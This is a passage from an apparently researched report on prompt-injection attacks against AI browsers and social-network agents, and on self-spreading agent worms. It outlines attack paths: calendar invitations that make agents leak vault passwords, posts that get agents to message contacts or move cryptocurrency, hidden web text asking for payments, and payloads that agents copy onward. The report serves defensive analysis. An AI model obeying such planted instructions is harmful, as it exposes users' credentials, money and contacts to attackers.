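Li and colleagues attribute the gap between 10 of 10 and 0 of 10 to the trust that agents place in established platforms. Chance would produce a split this extreme less than once in 100,000 experiments. But unlike the agents that received the address directly, those that came through Reddit had also read a post telling them that the website was part of the user's task. The wording of that post may well have mattered more than Reddit's reputation. To separate the two explanations, the team would have had to put the same post on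 an unknown website.

The team's other comparison fits this interpretation. The simplest posts, which had no pictures and hardly any justification, worked best. They presented the attacker's link as a step in the user's task, as did the most successful advertisement in the study by Wang and colleagues.

### PleaseFix, and a comment on X

The security company Zenity has since demonstrated attacks on most of the leading AI browsers. Zenity (2026) announced the first of them on March 3 as PleaseFix, its name for a family of attacks. The company calls them zero-click, which is accurate in the broad sense of the term.

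The main PleaseFix case used a calendar invitation rather than social-media content or an image. Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* describes an invitation with instructions far below the normal meeting details in its description. When the user asked Comet to deal with the meeting, the agent opened her 1Password vault, revealed a stored password and sent it to the attacker. This was possible because the 1Password browser extension signed in automatically and stayed unlocked for up to eight hours by default. In a second version, the agent changed the 1Password account password and sent out the recovery details, which gave the attacker the whole vault. Two-factor authentication would have prevented that takeover, but not the theft of individual passwords.

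Zenity Labs says that emails, documents and web pages could carry the same kind of attack. Brave's result makes this plausible, but Zenity Labs tested only the invitation.

Zenity later demonstrated an attack through social media on ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser. According to SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking*, the attacker left a comment with a link in a thread on X. The user asked Atlas to do something routine, such as sign her up for a newsletter mentioned in a post. Atlas followed the attacker's link to a page with further instructions, opened WhatsApp in the browser, read her contact list and sent each contact a phishing message. As in the refrigerator experiment, the post only had to lead the agent to the attacker's website.

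In another version, Atlas filled the user's Amazon basket and changed the delivery address to the attacker's. OpenAI had prevented Atlas from pressing the final purchase button, so the agent asked Amazon's shopping assistant to place the order.

SecurityWeek compares these attacks to cross-site request forgery, an older technique in which a malicious page makes a visitor's browser send a request to a site where the visitor is logged in. An agent gives the attacker more, because it can read the pages it opens and pass on their contents. With a forged request, the attacker can change something on the site but normally can't read the response.

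Zenity told OpenAI about the attack in January 2026. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had described a security update for Atlas that included a newly trained model, after its automated tests found a new class of prompt injections. Zenity may have tested its attack before the update came out, so it isn't clear that the attack defeated the update. OpenAI had also written that prompt injection was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", as Fortune (2025) reported, and compared it to scams aimed at people.

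Zenity disclosed an attack on Anthropic's Claude in Chrome at the same time, but this one arrived by email. When the user asked Claude to summarise her latest messages, the attacker obtained her inbox and Google Drive files. Zenity also took over a test victim's X account this way, so the social network was a target rather than the source of the attack.

### Where the fixes stand

Zenity's *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities* reports that Perplexity blocked Comet from opening files on the user's computer after an earlier attack, and that Zenity bypassed the block twice and reported both bypasses to Perplexity. Several of the other cases have no confirmed fix.

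| Product attacked | Carrier | Made public | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Computer Use (Li and colleagues) | Reddit posts | February 2025 | The paper reports no fix |
| Comet, page summary (Chaikin and Sahib) | Reddit comment | August 20, 2025 | Perplexity said it was fixed; Brave later found the fix incomplete |
| Gemini CLI and other products (Trail of Bits) | Uploaded image | August 21, 2025 | The firm's account reports no fix |
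| Comet, screenshot (Chaikin and Sahib) | Image containing faint text | October 21, 2025 | Brave's account reports no fix |
| Comet with 1Password (Zenity Labs) | Calendar invitation | March 3, 2026 | Perplexity added detection and stricter confirmation; 1Password's new protections are off by default |
| ChatGPT Atlas (SecurityWeek) | Comment on X | August 2026 | Unpatched when published; OpenAI has since retired the browser |
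| Claude in Chrome (SecurityWeek) | Email | August 2026 | Unpatched when published; Anthropic classed the reports as "informative" |

A company may have fixed a product even if public accounts of the attack don't mention a fix, because it can change a model or a filter on its own servers without telling anyone. Willison (2025) noted on the day Brave published its screenshot attack that Brave's post left it unclear whether Perplexity had dealt with the problem.

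Demonstrations against released products can go out of date quickly. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* set August 9, 2026, as the date Atlas would stop working, days after Zenity's disclosure. OpenAI moved the browsing features to the ChatGPT desktop app and a Chrome extension. Those products may have the same weakness, since they also read web pages and act through the user's logins, but the Atlas demonstration doesn't establish that they do.

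### How much one success proves

A successful demonstration proves that an attack path existed on one version of a product, with one set of permissions and settings. A vendor can start work on a fix without knowing the attack's success rate. Unlike the laboratory work, the Comet and Atlas cases show that a stranger's comment on a real social network could enter a commercial agent's input, change what the agent did and lead to a harmful action in the user's account.

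Of the seven steps from publication to harm, the demonstrations cover the later ones and provide almost no evidence about ranking. In Brave's demonstration, the user opened the page that held the attacker's comment. In real use, most people who ask for a summary will be on a page without a malicious comment, and nobody can estimate from a video how many will be on a page with one.

A video doesn't show how reliable the attack is either. A researcher looking for a flaw can reasonably try ten wordings and record the one that works. Small changes in wording can make an attack fail. In the Comet audit by Trail of Bits, one attack stopped working after the testers made minor corrections to the text, because the assistant then recognised it as fraudulent.

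Researchers publish successful attacks far more readily than failed ones. Chaikin and Sahib looked at several agents, including Nanobrowser, but their first post describes only the flaw in Comet. Their second reports that visible instructions on an attacker's website worked against another browser, Fellou, and mentions that Fellou showed some resistance to hidden instructions. We therefore can't estimate from the published cases what share of products is vulnerable.

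Later summaries can easily blur the distinction between a demonstration and an attack on real users. An entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, *Critical Security Flaws in AI-Powered Browsers Enable Zero-Click Attacks and Data Breaches* (2026), covers Zenity's presentation at the Black Hat security conference. According to its summary, labelled "AI generated", the flaws allow attackers to hijack agents, "causing significant harm to users' privacy and property". The explanation below it treats the WhatsApp messages as harm that had already happened, then describes the attack as a researchers' proof of concept. Anyone using such entries to estimate how often criminals hijack AI browsers would count a conference presentation as an attack.

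## What has been observed on live networks and websites

People outside research have been hijacking bots on social networks since at least 2022. That year, Remoteli.io, a site that collects remote job listings, ran a Twitter bot that used GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, to reply automatically to any tweet mentioning remote work. On September 15, Twitter users discovered that they could make the bot write something else by mentioning remote work and telling it to ignore its task.

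Twitter users used prompt injection to make a GPT-3 bot post replies that Ars Technica's *Twitter pranksters derail GPT-3 bot with newly discovered “prompt injection” hack* (2022) describes as embarrassing and ridiculous. In one reply, which Willison saved, the bot threatened to overthrow the president if he didn't support remote work. According to The Decoder, users also made the bot reveal its instructions, which told it to be positive about remote work and to write as "we".

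This text-only attack was zero-click in the strict sense, because the bot read strangers' tweets as they arrived, without anyone at Remoteli.io having to act. It succeeded on a live network, but it produced only silly or offensive tweets under the company's name, because the bot only posted replies.

### Agents that check a feed every half hour

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. Its creator, Matt Schlicht, modelled it loosely on Reddit. Agents post, comment and vote in topic communities, while people can only watch. Many of the agents run on OpenClaw, which was released in November 2025. *How do AI agents talk about science and research?* (Wieczorek, 2026) lists what OpenClaw can do on its owner's computer, including reading and sending email, managing a calendar and buying things online.

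*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) describes how such an agent comes to read the feed. The owner installs Moltbook's "skill", a text file that instructs the agent to add Moltbook to its list of recurring tasks, which OpenClaw's scheduler runs every 30 minutes by default. Each time, without any involvement from the owner, the agent downloads a checklist from Moltbook's server and follows it. It reads the feed and may comment on a post or write one of its own.

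An agent that follows Moltbook's checklist takes in outside text both from strangers' posts and from the checklist itself, which the site's operators can change at any time. Zerhoudi and colleagues used archived copies of the instruction files to find six changes within 40 days, then looked for effects on the site. After the checklist was redesigned on March 1, daily posts fell by half. General advice, such as to upvote good posts, had little effect until it became a step in the checklist.

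The agents' owners had chosen to install the checklist, so the fact that the agents followed it isn't evidence of prompt injection. But anyone who took control of that one file could instruct every agent that downloads it. A stranger who writes a post is less able to instruct the agents, since the checklist tells them to read posts and not to obey them.

Moderators would also have very little time to remove a malicious post. The median time to a post's first comment was 55 seconds, even though each agent checks only every half hour. This is presumably because so many agents check at different times.

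### How many of the agents were unattended?

Moltbook claimed 1.5 million autonomous agents within days of its launch. According to Fortune (2026), the cloud security company Wiz found that about 17,000 people controlled them, an average of 88 each. Moltbook had no way to check whether an "agent" was a person with a script.

Li (2026), a researcher at Tsinghua University, tried to use timing to distinguish autonomous agents from human-influenced ones. An agent on a timer should post at fairly regular intervals, while one that posts when a person tells it to will post irregularly. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between each agent's posts by their average, then classed agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced. Over fourteen days, the test classed 15.3% of active agents as autonomous and 54.8% as human-influenced, with about 30% in between.

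These findings are a good reason to doubt stories about what Moltbook's agents "wanted". They are less relevant to zero-click attacks, because they concern who was behind the posts, while an attack depends on whether an agent reads them. An owner might dictate a post but still leave the agent to read the feed by itself. A script that only posts can't be hijacked through the feed, because it doesn't read it.

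The number of agents that read the site unattended is unknown. The site listed 2.85 million agents on March 3, but the 1.3 million posts that Zerhoudi and colleagues collected by March 9 came from only about 121,000 accounts. Their collection was incomplete, but the gap suggests that most registered agents never posted, and many may not have been reading either.

### What 18.4% measures

A frequently cited figure is that 18.4% of Moltbook posts contained "action-inducing" language. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (Manik and Wang, 2026) reported this figure after analysing 39,026 posts from a public archive covering 14,490 agents. The paper used a list of cues that included verbs such as "use" and "run", expressions such as "should" and "need to", and markers such as "how to". It scored each post by dividing the number of cues by the post's length, and classified the 7,173 posts that scored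 above zero, meaning they contained at least one cue, as action-inducing.

A single "should" was therefore enough for a post to count. A post advising other agents to back up their files would count, and so would one that tried to steal their passwords, but a malicious post phrased as a story might not. The 18.4% figure is, if anything, oddly low for a list that includes such common words.

Manik and Wang state that the score doesn't measure intent and that they had no data on whether any agent carried out an instruction. They also describe the posts as free of human-generated content, which the findings by Wiz and Li contradict.

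They also looked at 5,712 comments and found that posts with cue words drew a larger share of warnings, which they interpreted as a rudimentary form of self-regulation. Here too they relied on keywords, so a comment containing "risky" could count as a warning. Even a real warning doesn't remove the post, and voting on Moltbook did almost nothing to bury bad content. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that only 1,084 of 6.7 million comments had received a downvote. They also found published access keys and discussions of hacking methods that nobody had moderated. An attacker could do real damage with the keys, but their publication doesn't show that anyone tricked an agent, because an agent can publish a key by mistake.

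### Attempts on Moltbook, and tests of whether agents obey

*Risk Assessment Report Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem* (Riegler and Gautam, 2026) reports a much smaller figure, based on a direct count of attacks. It identified 506 prompt injections aimed at AI readers among 19,802 posts and 2,812 comments from the site's first days, January 28 to 31, or about 2.2% of the items. That is a high rate for a public network. If it held across the feed, an agent that read 50 items at each check would encounter an average of about one injection per check.

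People were behind at least some of the manipulation. In *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale*, Simula, the Norwegian research institute where Riegler and Gautam work, names two accounts as the most prolific manipulators. Riegler says there that somebody had instructed the agents to behave that way. Zenity Labs' *Agent-to-Agent Exploitation in the Wild* also reports attacks on Moltbook that appeared to be designed for other agents, but leaves open whether people or agents devised them.

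None of this shows that an agent obeyed. To find out, researchers have to publish something themselves and watch for a response that only an obedient agent would give. In the largest test of this kind, Zenity Labs' *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map*, the team posted links to a website it controlled in several communities and recorded who visited. In less than a week, more than 1,000 distinct agent endpoints in over 70 countries contacted the site. The Decoder reports more than 1,600 visits in total, with 468 of the endpoints in the United States and 72 in Germany.

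This is the best available evidence that strangers' posts can trigger actions by many unattended agents on a live network. It doesn't give a success rate, because nobody knows how many agents read the posts. A thousand endpoints would be less than 0.1% of the 1.5 million registered agents, or a little under 1% of the 121,000 accounts known to have posted. People can also read Moltbook, so the count depends on how reliably Zenity Labs distinguished agents' visits from human visits.

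Opening a link is also a small request, since agents do it all the time as part of legitimate tasks, and the link in Zenity Labs' test was harmless. Zenity Labs points out that a malicious actor could have included far more harmful instructions, but the agents might not have obeyed them. A researcher at the security company Tenable posted on Moltbook asking agents to run a command and to share information about their computers. The researcher reported "minimal success", though some agents did give information away, and thought a determined attacker could do better. Together, the two tests suggest that getting Moltbook's agents to visit a website was much easier than getting them to run a command, though the Tenable experiment was small and the posts weren't comparable.

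Zenity Labs also tested different kinds of posts in a controlled environment. According to The Decoder, posts with a narrative worked and crude injections didn't. Blunt orders also failed in the advertising experiment by Wang and colleagues. This makes attempts hard to count, since the injections researchers recognise most easily may be the least likely to work.

### A wallet that took orders from Grok's replies

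The clearest case of a financial loss happened on X in May 2026 and involved two bots. Grok, xAI's chatbot, replies publicly when people tag it in a post. Bankrbot, run by the cryptocurrency trading service Bankr, carries out transactions that users request in ordinary language, including in public posts. Bankr automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, and whoever controls the account controls the wallet. It had created one for Grok's account.

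CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* reconstructs the attack from posts on X and the transaction record:

1. The attacker tagged Grok in a post that contained a message in Morse code.
2. Grok decoded the message and published the result, which tagged Bankrbot and asked it to send tokens to the attacker.
3. Bankrbot treated Grok's reply as a command from the wallet's owner and sent three billion DRB, a cryptocurrency token.

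CryptoSlate values the tokens at $155,000 to $200,000, and other accounts say about $150,000. A Bankr developer known as 0xDeployer said 80% of the funds had come back and that the company would discuss the rest with the token's community.

The main facts are well supported. Bankrbot reported the transfer on May 4, the blockchain records it, and the developer publicly explained what went wrong. Some details are less certain because the attacker's post is no longer available and CryptoSlate couldn't examine it. Accounts also differ on a membership token that gave Grok's wallet wider transfer rights. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* and *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) report that the attacker sent the token to the wallet, whereas CryptoSlate writes that the attacker found it already there.

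The failure was in Bankr's system. Decoding Morse code is an ordinary request for a chatbot, and Grok could not move the tokens directly. Bankrbot, which could move them, treated a public reply as sufficient authorization. xAI could have prevented the theft by stopping Grok from publishing commands addressed to other bots, but Bankr could not reasonably rely on that, because anyone on X can get Grok to write almost anything.

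Bankr had known about this risk for more than a year. According to Bankless, a user talked Grok into sending about 4 ether, another cryptocurrency, from its Bankr wallet on March 7, 2025, and Bankr then stopped responding to Grok. 0xDeployer said that an earlier version of the agent had a fixed rule to ignore Grok's replies, which was meant to stop one language model from passing an injection to another. The developers didn't carry the rule over when they rewrote the agent, but they have since added a stronger block.

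Grok and Bankrbot both acted on public posts automatically, so nobody on the victim's side had to do anything, as in the Remoteli.io case. The attacker addressed Grok openly instead of planting text for it to find, so the attack wasn't a typical indirect injection. Only Bankrbot was misled through content, because the command reached it in another account's post.

A loss involving an agent isn't always evidence of prompt injection. On May 19, an attacker got into 14 Bankr wallets, but the cause is disputed, so the case can't count as a confirmed injection. In Bitcoinist's *Crypto AI Platform Bankr Locks Down System* (2026), Yu Xian, founder of the security firm SlowMist, blames the connection between Grok and Bankrbot. But one of the victims, Austen Allred, saw no sign that anyone had logged into his Bankr account, which suggested that the attacker had obtained the private keys some other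 way. Bankr also warned users to check for malware.

*Holding Agents Accountable* describes the other case, in which an agent called Lobstar Wilde sent a stranger all of its roughly 52 million tokens, worth about $450,000 by its operator's estimate. The stranger had asked for about $320 in cryptocurrency. The operator's side reported the payment as an error, and nobody appears to have planned it. The loss was at least twice as large as the one from Grok's wallet.

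### Websites that ask agents for money

Criminals have also planted instructions on their own websites. In July 2026, the security company Zscaler described two such campaigns in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*. Neither used social media, and the attackers had to rely on search engines to bring agents to their pages.

One site imitated the documentation for a Python library. The attacker filled the page with search terms so that a coding agent looking for help might find it, and placed text outside the visible part of the page claiming that the agent needed a $3 licence to fix an error. The text included a way to pay by card or in cryptocurrency. The same claim appeared in the page's structured data, which is meant for search engines but which some agents may trust more than ordinary page text. People who visited the site also saw the payment options, so the scam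 didn't depend entirely on agents.

Zscaler traced the site to a GitHub account with ten code repositories, each linked to a similar website. SC Media reports that other sites asked for small payments to settle copyright disputes or download market analyses.

To test the fake documentation, Zscaler built an agent that could browse the web and make payments, and ran it on 26 language models in a sandbox with no real money. The agent paid when running on four of them (15%): Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.2 90B Vision, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The two Llama models date from 2024, but Gemini 3 Flash is much more recent, so age doesn't fully explain why these models paid. The test deliberately favoured the attacker, since the agent had no spending limit and didn't need approval for a payment. The 15% figure isn't an estimate of how many real agents would pay, which depends on which models people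 use and how many agents have access to money.

The other campaign imitated DeBank, a service that tracks cryptocurrency holdings. Hidden text instructed models to treat the fake site as the official one. No model accepted the fake site when Zscaler also supplied the real DeBank site. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake one when it appeared among other web sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it was the only source.

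Zscaler found no confirmed payment by a real agent. The cryptocurrency wallet on the fake documentation site had received money, but in larger amounts than the site requested, so Zscaler suspects the money came from earlier attacks. The "measurable real-world impact" that the company describes was measured in its sandbox. The OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), another AI-generated incident entry, states that the campaigns resulted in financial losses, which Zscaler's report doesn't support.

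Broader surveys of planted instructions on websites have the same limitation. A crawler can find text addressed to AI systems, but it can't record which agents read the page or what they did next. It also has to distinguish attacks from harmless instructions. For example, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, opens a report on malicious prompt injection by telling AI agents not to follow the commands quoted in it. A simple search for instructions to agents would flag both this warning and a scam.

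### Attempts, successes and losses

These cases provide evidence of different things. Some show that attackers tried, some that agents obeyed, and very few that anybody lost money.

| Case | Who made the attempt | Did an agent obey? | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remoteli.io's Twitter bot, 2022 | Twitter users | Yes, in public replies | Embarrassment |
| 506 injections on Moltbook (Riegler and Gautam) | Various accounts | Not measured | Not measured |
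| Links on Moltbook (Zenity Labs) | Researchers | Over 1,000 endpoints visited the site | None; the request was harmless |
| Grok and Bankrbot, 2026 | An unknown X user | Yes, by sending tokens | At least $150,000 taken, 80% returned |
| Payment websites (Zscaler) | Criminals | Only in a sandbox, with 4 of 26 models | None confirmed |

The Grok case is the only one in the table in which an outside attacker took money, and it depended on an unusual bot that accepted payment orders in public posts. There could be many more successful attacks than the table shows, because a user whose agent pays $3 for a fake licence may never notice the charge, or may not realise that a web page caused it.

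None of the real attacks in the table used an image. The Morse code was typed into the post as dots and dashes, and the instructions on the fake websites were hidden text. This is consistent with attackers preferring the easiest method.

Image attacks can be harder to notice than text attacks, so the lack of reported cases is weaker evidence that nobody has tried them. Twitter users could see the Remoteli.io bot's strange replies directly below the tweets that caused them. If an altered photograph made an agent send a private message, the photograph would look normal to anyone who checked the feed afterwards. To trace the message to the photograph, an investigator would have to suspect the photograph and have a record of what was on the agent's screen at the time.

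## Models and simulations of spread between agents

In the theft from Grok's wallet, one bot's post made another bot act. The chain stopped there, because Bankrbot sent the tokens without passing the attacker's instruction on to a third bot. Security researchers call an attack a worm if each victim sends copies of it to new victims. On a social network, this would require three things:

- The hijacked agent republishes the payload, by resharing the post or writing a new one that contains it.
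- Other agents read the new copy.
- The copy still works. An agent that summarises a post may drop the instruction, and a platform that re-encodes a picture may spoil the pixel changes.

Even then, the attack dies out unless each hijacked agent spreads it, on average, to more than one other. Epidemiologists call this average the reproduction number.

The idea that injected prompts could spread between agents is almost as old as indirect prompt injection. In *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), Greshake and colleagues gave a mock email assistant a message that told it to send the same message to all the user's contacts, and the assistant wrote the emails. The researchers supplied both the message and the contacts.

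### One image among a million simulated agents

*Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known simulation of spread. Most of the agents ran on LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model, and each had an invented personality and an album of ten images. In every round, the software paired the agents at random. One agent in each pair picked an image from its album and asked a question about it. The other answered and added the image to its own album, replacing the oldest one.

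The researchers altered an image so that agents would pick it over the others in their albums, and both agents in a pair would then write a particular harmful sentence. They put the image in one agent's album in a group of 256. By the 24th round, nearly all the agents had written the sentence at least once. In the largest run, with about a million agents, this took fewer than 32 rounds, though the researchers started with the image in 1,024 albums to save computing time.

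The harm was only text. In one test, the agents wrote a function call instead of a sentence, but the function was a placeholder.

The simulation also made republishing easy. Once an agent had picked the image, the software automatically sent it to the other agent and stored it there. An agent on a social network would have to decide to reshare a post and then press the right button.

When the researchers used smaller pixel changes, the image sometimes kept spreading even though the agents no longer wrote the exact sentence the attacker wanted.

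### When the infection dies out

Gu and colleagues describe the spread with an equation like those used for infectious diseases. Let c be the share of agents that carry the image, β the chance that a carrier infects a non-carrier when it asks a question, and γ the chance that a carrier loses the image in a given round. Then:

dc/dt = βc(1 − c)/2 − γc

The first term counts new infections. It includes the factor 1/2 because only half the agents ask questions in each round, and c(1 − c) because a carrier has to meet a non-carrier. The second term counts recoveries.

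While carriers are rare, each one infects about β/2 others per round and stays a carrier for 1/γ rounds, so the reproduction number is β/(2γ). If β is at most 2γ, the infection dies out. Otherwise the share of carriers settles at 1 − 2γ/β, however few there were at the start.

The table shows two invented cases, calculated round by round, with 10,000 agents and 100 initial carriers. The infection rate is 0.6 in both, and only the recovery rate differs.

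| Round | Carriers if γ = 0.1 (reproduction number 3) | Carriers if γ = 0.4 (reproduction number 0.75) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 581 | 34 |
| 20 | 2,584 | 12 |
| 30 | 5,540 | 4 |
| Long run | 6,667 | 0 |

Above the threshold, a larger population gives little protection. With perfect infection and no recovery, an attack takes only about 14 more rounds to spread through a billion agents than through a million.

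Gu and colleagues point out that any defence that keeps β at or below 2γ is guaranteed to work, but they leave open how to build one. They tested smaller albums, which make agents lose the image sooner. When they cut the album from ten images to two, the image still spread, but it took until round 19 or 20 to affect 90% of agents, instead of about round 16.

### A worm made of ordinary text

Gu and colleagues also tried readable instructions, both in a picture and in the chat history, but these infected no agents. Readable text did spread in *Here Comes The AI Worm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2024). The two studies used different models and set-ups, so their results don't show that images spread better than text.

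Cohen and colleagues attacked an email assistant they had built. It stored incoming emails and, when the user asked for a draft, added the most relevant ones to the model's input, much as Copilot did in the EchoLeak attack. The attacker's email contained instructions for the model to copy those same instructions into the draft and to add private details from the user's other emails. When the user sent the draft, the recipient's assistant stored it, and the cycle could start again.

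The researchers tested this on 100 emails from each of 20 employees' mailboxes in the public Enron email collection. When the assistant retrieved 20 emails per request, about one in five replies contained both an exact copy of the payload and some private data. The rate was similar when the assistant expanded a draft the user had begun, but lower when it had only a subject line.

Twenty emails is a fifth of such a small mailbox. In a mailbox of 10,000, the attacker's email would compete with far more emails for those 20 places. The attack email's opening paragraph also strongly affected how often the assistant retrieved it. When the assistant retrieved 70% of the mailbox, it included the attack email 77.1% of the time if the email opened with a description of Enron, but only 19.5% of the time if it opened with general greetings.

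The text survived copying well. The team simulated chains in which each of the 20 employees' assistants passed the email to the next, assuming that every assistant retrieved it. More than 90% of copies still worked up to the 11th step, and between 40% and 80% did at the 20th, depending on how many emails the assistant retrieved. Almost all copies still worked at the end of the chain with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 64% with Gemini 1.5 Pro.

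Schneier (2024) writes in *LLM Prompt Injection Worm* that an earlier version of the study included an image that made the assistant forward the message.

The paper calls the worm zero-click, which fits the broad sense of the term, although a user still has to ask for a draft and send it. Anyone who read the draft before sending it would see a block of strange instructions. The worm can't choose its recipients, so the private data goes to whomever the user was writing to, not to the attacker. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) fairly describes the study as evidence that such a worm is feasible, not as an observation of one on public email.

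### Did the Oxford team demonstrate a worm?

Aichberger and colleagues end their paper on altered images by suggesting that a hijacked agent could post or share the image, so that other agents would see it and do the same. They say this potential represents, to their knowledge, "the first demonstration of an *OS agent computer worm*" ("OS agent" is their term for a computer-use agent). They leave systematic exploration to future work.

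The paper's experiments don't support the word "demonstration". Neither of the two attacks tested made an agent reshare anything, and the experiments included no second agent that could pick up the image from the first. The introduction makes only the weaker claim that an image would resemble a worm if it made agents like, comment on or share the post containing it.

The website attack made the model write several commands in a row, including opening a browser and typing an address, which is part of what a worm would need. An image that encodes a command to reshare a post is therefore plausible. But the reshare button moves with the post, and the attack could fail at each new agent because the image is in a different position or the attack wasn't built for that agent's model.

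### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

*Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025) similarly extends a tested attack into a proposed worm. In the test, researchers used an email's subject line to make Google's Gemini assistant leak the subject of another email. The proposed worm would also collect the user's contacts and send them the same payload. In the ZombieAgent attack on ChatGPT, the attacker's server sent the payload. This avoids copying errors because every victim receives a fresh copy, but defenders can block the server.

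Brodt and colleagues list a demonstration called AgentHopper that spread between AI coding assistants through git repositories, the shared folders in which programmers keep their code. The assistants' work involves reading and changing files there, so the payload can persist in a repository and spread to other assistants.

*AgentWorm* (2026) describes an attack that copies itself between installations of OpenClaw, the software behind many of Moltbook's agents. The paper dismisses earlier worms as single-step attacks in toy sandboxes. That is a little unfair to Cohen and colleagues, who simulated chains of 20 steps. However, they built their own assistant, while OpenClaw is software that people use.

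The design closest to an agent that checks a feed on a timer comes from Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*. They tested three open-source agent frameworks, which they don't name because the developers are still working on fixes. The agents ran in closed test environments and shared a messaging channel such as Slack or Telegram. The attack had four steps:

1. An ordinary test account posted one message in the channel.
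2. An agent read it and wrote the instruction, or a version of it, into a file of pending tasks.
3. When the agent's timer next went off, it read the file and posted the payload in the channel.
4. Another agent read that post and did the same.

The attack is zero-click in the strict sense because nobody had to do anything after the first message. It infected chains of three agents on each framework, and a chain that crossed from one framework to another. Agents that keep summaries instead of full messages could have stopped the spread, so the researchers used language models to search for payloads that would survive rewording. These payloads kept more of their effect than ordinary ones, though the paper gives no figures.

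Zha and Wang report that both models they tested, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, obeyed every time, but they don't give the number of trials. Both are small models from before the latest generation. The paper also warns that every reachable agent could be compromised within minutes, but it extrapolates this from chains of three agents.

One test separated persistence from spread by turning off an agent's abilities one at a time. When the agent couldn't send messages, the payload stayed in its files but didn't reach other agents. When it couldn't write files, the payload spread but didn't persist.

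*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes an experiment in which a worm used a language model to work out how to break into each computer on an isolated virtual network. The worm didn't depend on the victims' agents reading anything, so it is a different kind of threat from the attacks covered in this report.

### What a real network would change

Some assumptions in *Agent Smith* make spreading harder than it would be on a social network. A simulated agent passes the image to at most one other agent per round, while a single post can reach thousands. If 100 agents read each reshared post, the attack grows as long as more than 1% of them are hijacked and reshare it. Most of the other differences make spreading harder on a real network than in the simulation.

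**Mixed models.** Gu and colleagues ran one test in which half the agents used one model and half used another. The image reached nearly all the agents, but they had built it to work on both models. If an image worked on no more than a third of agents and the rest never passed it on, it would die out at the rates in the first column of the table.

Random pairing gives every agent the same chance of meeting every other agent, but a ranked feed does not. In a ranked feed, a payload could stay within a small group, or it could reach one popular account and spread widely. An average infection rate does not distinguish between these outcomes. Hijacked agents might also push the post containing the payload up the ranking by liking it, but none of these experiments tested this.

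**Image re-encoding.** The image in *Agent Smith* survived random resizing, flipping and JPEG compression. The researchers had prepared it for this processing and allowed larger pixel changes than in their main tests. They also gave the agents the image by itself, not in a screenshot. Resharing may damage an image less than the first upload, since a platform can show the stored file again without recompressing it.

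In the equation, each agent recovers separately, but a platform can remove all the reshares at once by deleting the original post, which is much more effective. This doesn't work if each hijacked agent writes a new post. Payloads that survive rewording would make those posts harder to find, because the copies needn't share any wording. Deleting posts also doesn't remove an instruction that an agent has already saved in its own files.

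Rate limits on posting lower the infection rate, β, but don't help agents recover. With the values in the first column of the table, a limit would have to cut β from 0.6 to 0.2 to stop the spread. If hijacked agents never recovered, only a complete ban on posting would stop the spread in this model, although slowing it would give moderators more time to find the malicious post.

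## Tests of content sanitisation, detection and model training

A worm can't start unless a first agent reads the payload and obeys it. Developers can try to prevent this by altering or removing parts of a post before the model reads it (content sanitisation), by running a detector and dropping any post it flags, or by training the model to ignore instructions it finds in content. In developers' own tests, the newest models resist almost all attacks that use written instructions and get only one attempt. The models do worse when the attacker can keep trying, and detectors have mostly failed on altered images.

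### Removing and marking text

Hidden text is the easiest payload to remove. The agent's software can delete elements that the browser doesn't display, words in the same colour as their background, and type too small to read. Such a filter could have removed the hidden instructions in Radware's email to ChatGPT users. The Reddit attack on Comet put its instructions inside a spoiler, and removing them would have needed a stricter rule, because readers can open spoilers and may want them in the summary. Some invisible text is also useful to an agent, such as button labels written for blind users.

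This kind of cleaning doesn't remove visible comments. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides a large collection of visible injections. The team, most of whom work at Perplexity, gathered pages that a deployed browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026. The final set contains 38,675 pages with injections, of which 32,187 came from real websites and the rest from BrowseSafe, the team's earlier test set. The researchers kept an injection only if it appeared in both the page's text and its screenshot, and they moved some to make them visible. Deleting hidden elements would therefore remove none of them, but because of this selection, the set can't be used to estimate how many real attackers hide their text.

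Like other surveys of websites, the collection shows that people plant such instructions but not whether agents obeyed them.

Converting a page to a simpler format can also remove a payload, for example one in code that the new format leaves out. But the conversion has to keep the text that people came to read, which includes any comment an attacker has posted.

A developer can also mark untrusted passages instead of removing them, an approach known as spotlighting. The software puts markers around a post or between its words, and the developer instructs the model in the system prompt not to follow commands in marked text. Comet did not separate untrusted text in this way. Marking leaves the whole post available for the model to summarise, but the model may ignore the markers. Marking is even less effective against false statements, such as a wrong website address, because the user wants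 the model to believe some of what it reads.

### Changing a picture before the model sees it

Blurring an image may weaken an adversarial perturbation, but it leaves legible text readable. Suppose four neighbouring pixels each have a brightness of 100 and an attacker changes them to 125, 75, 125 and 75. If the software replaces each pair with its average, all four return to 100. A black letter stroke four pixels wide on a white background stays dark after the same averaging, with at most some grey at its edges.

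Real perturbations aren't this regular, so averaging removes only part of them. The table lists what each measure could do in principle.

| Measure | What it can weaken or reveal | What it leaves intact | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-encoding, such as JPEG compression | Fine pixel changes | Legible words, and changes prepared for compression | Some lost detail |
| Blurring | Fine pixel changes | Legible words | Small labels become hard to read |
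| Resizing | Changes computed for another size | Legible words | Small text and buttons |
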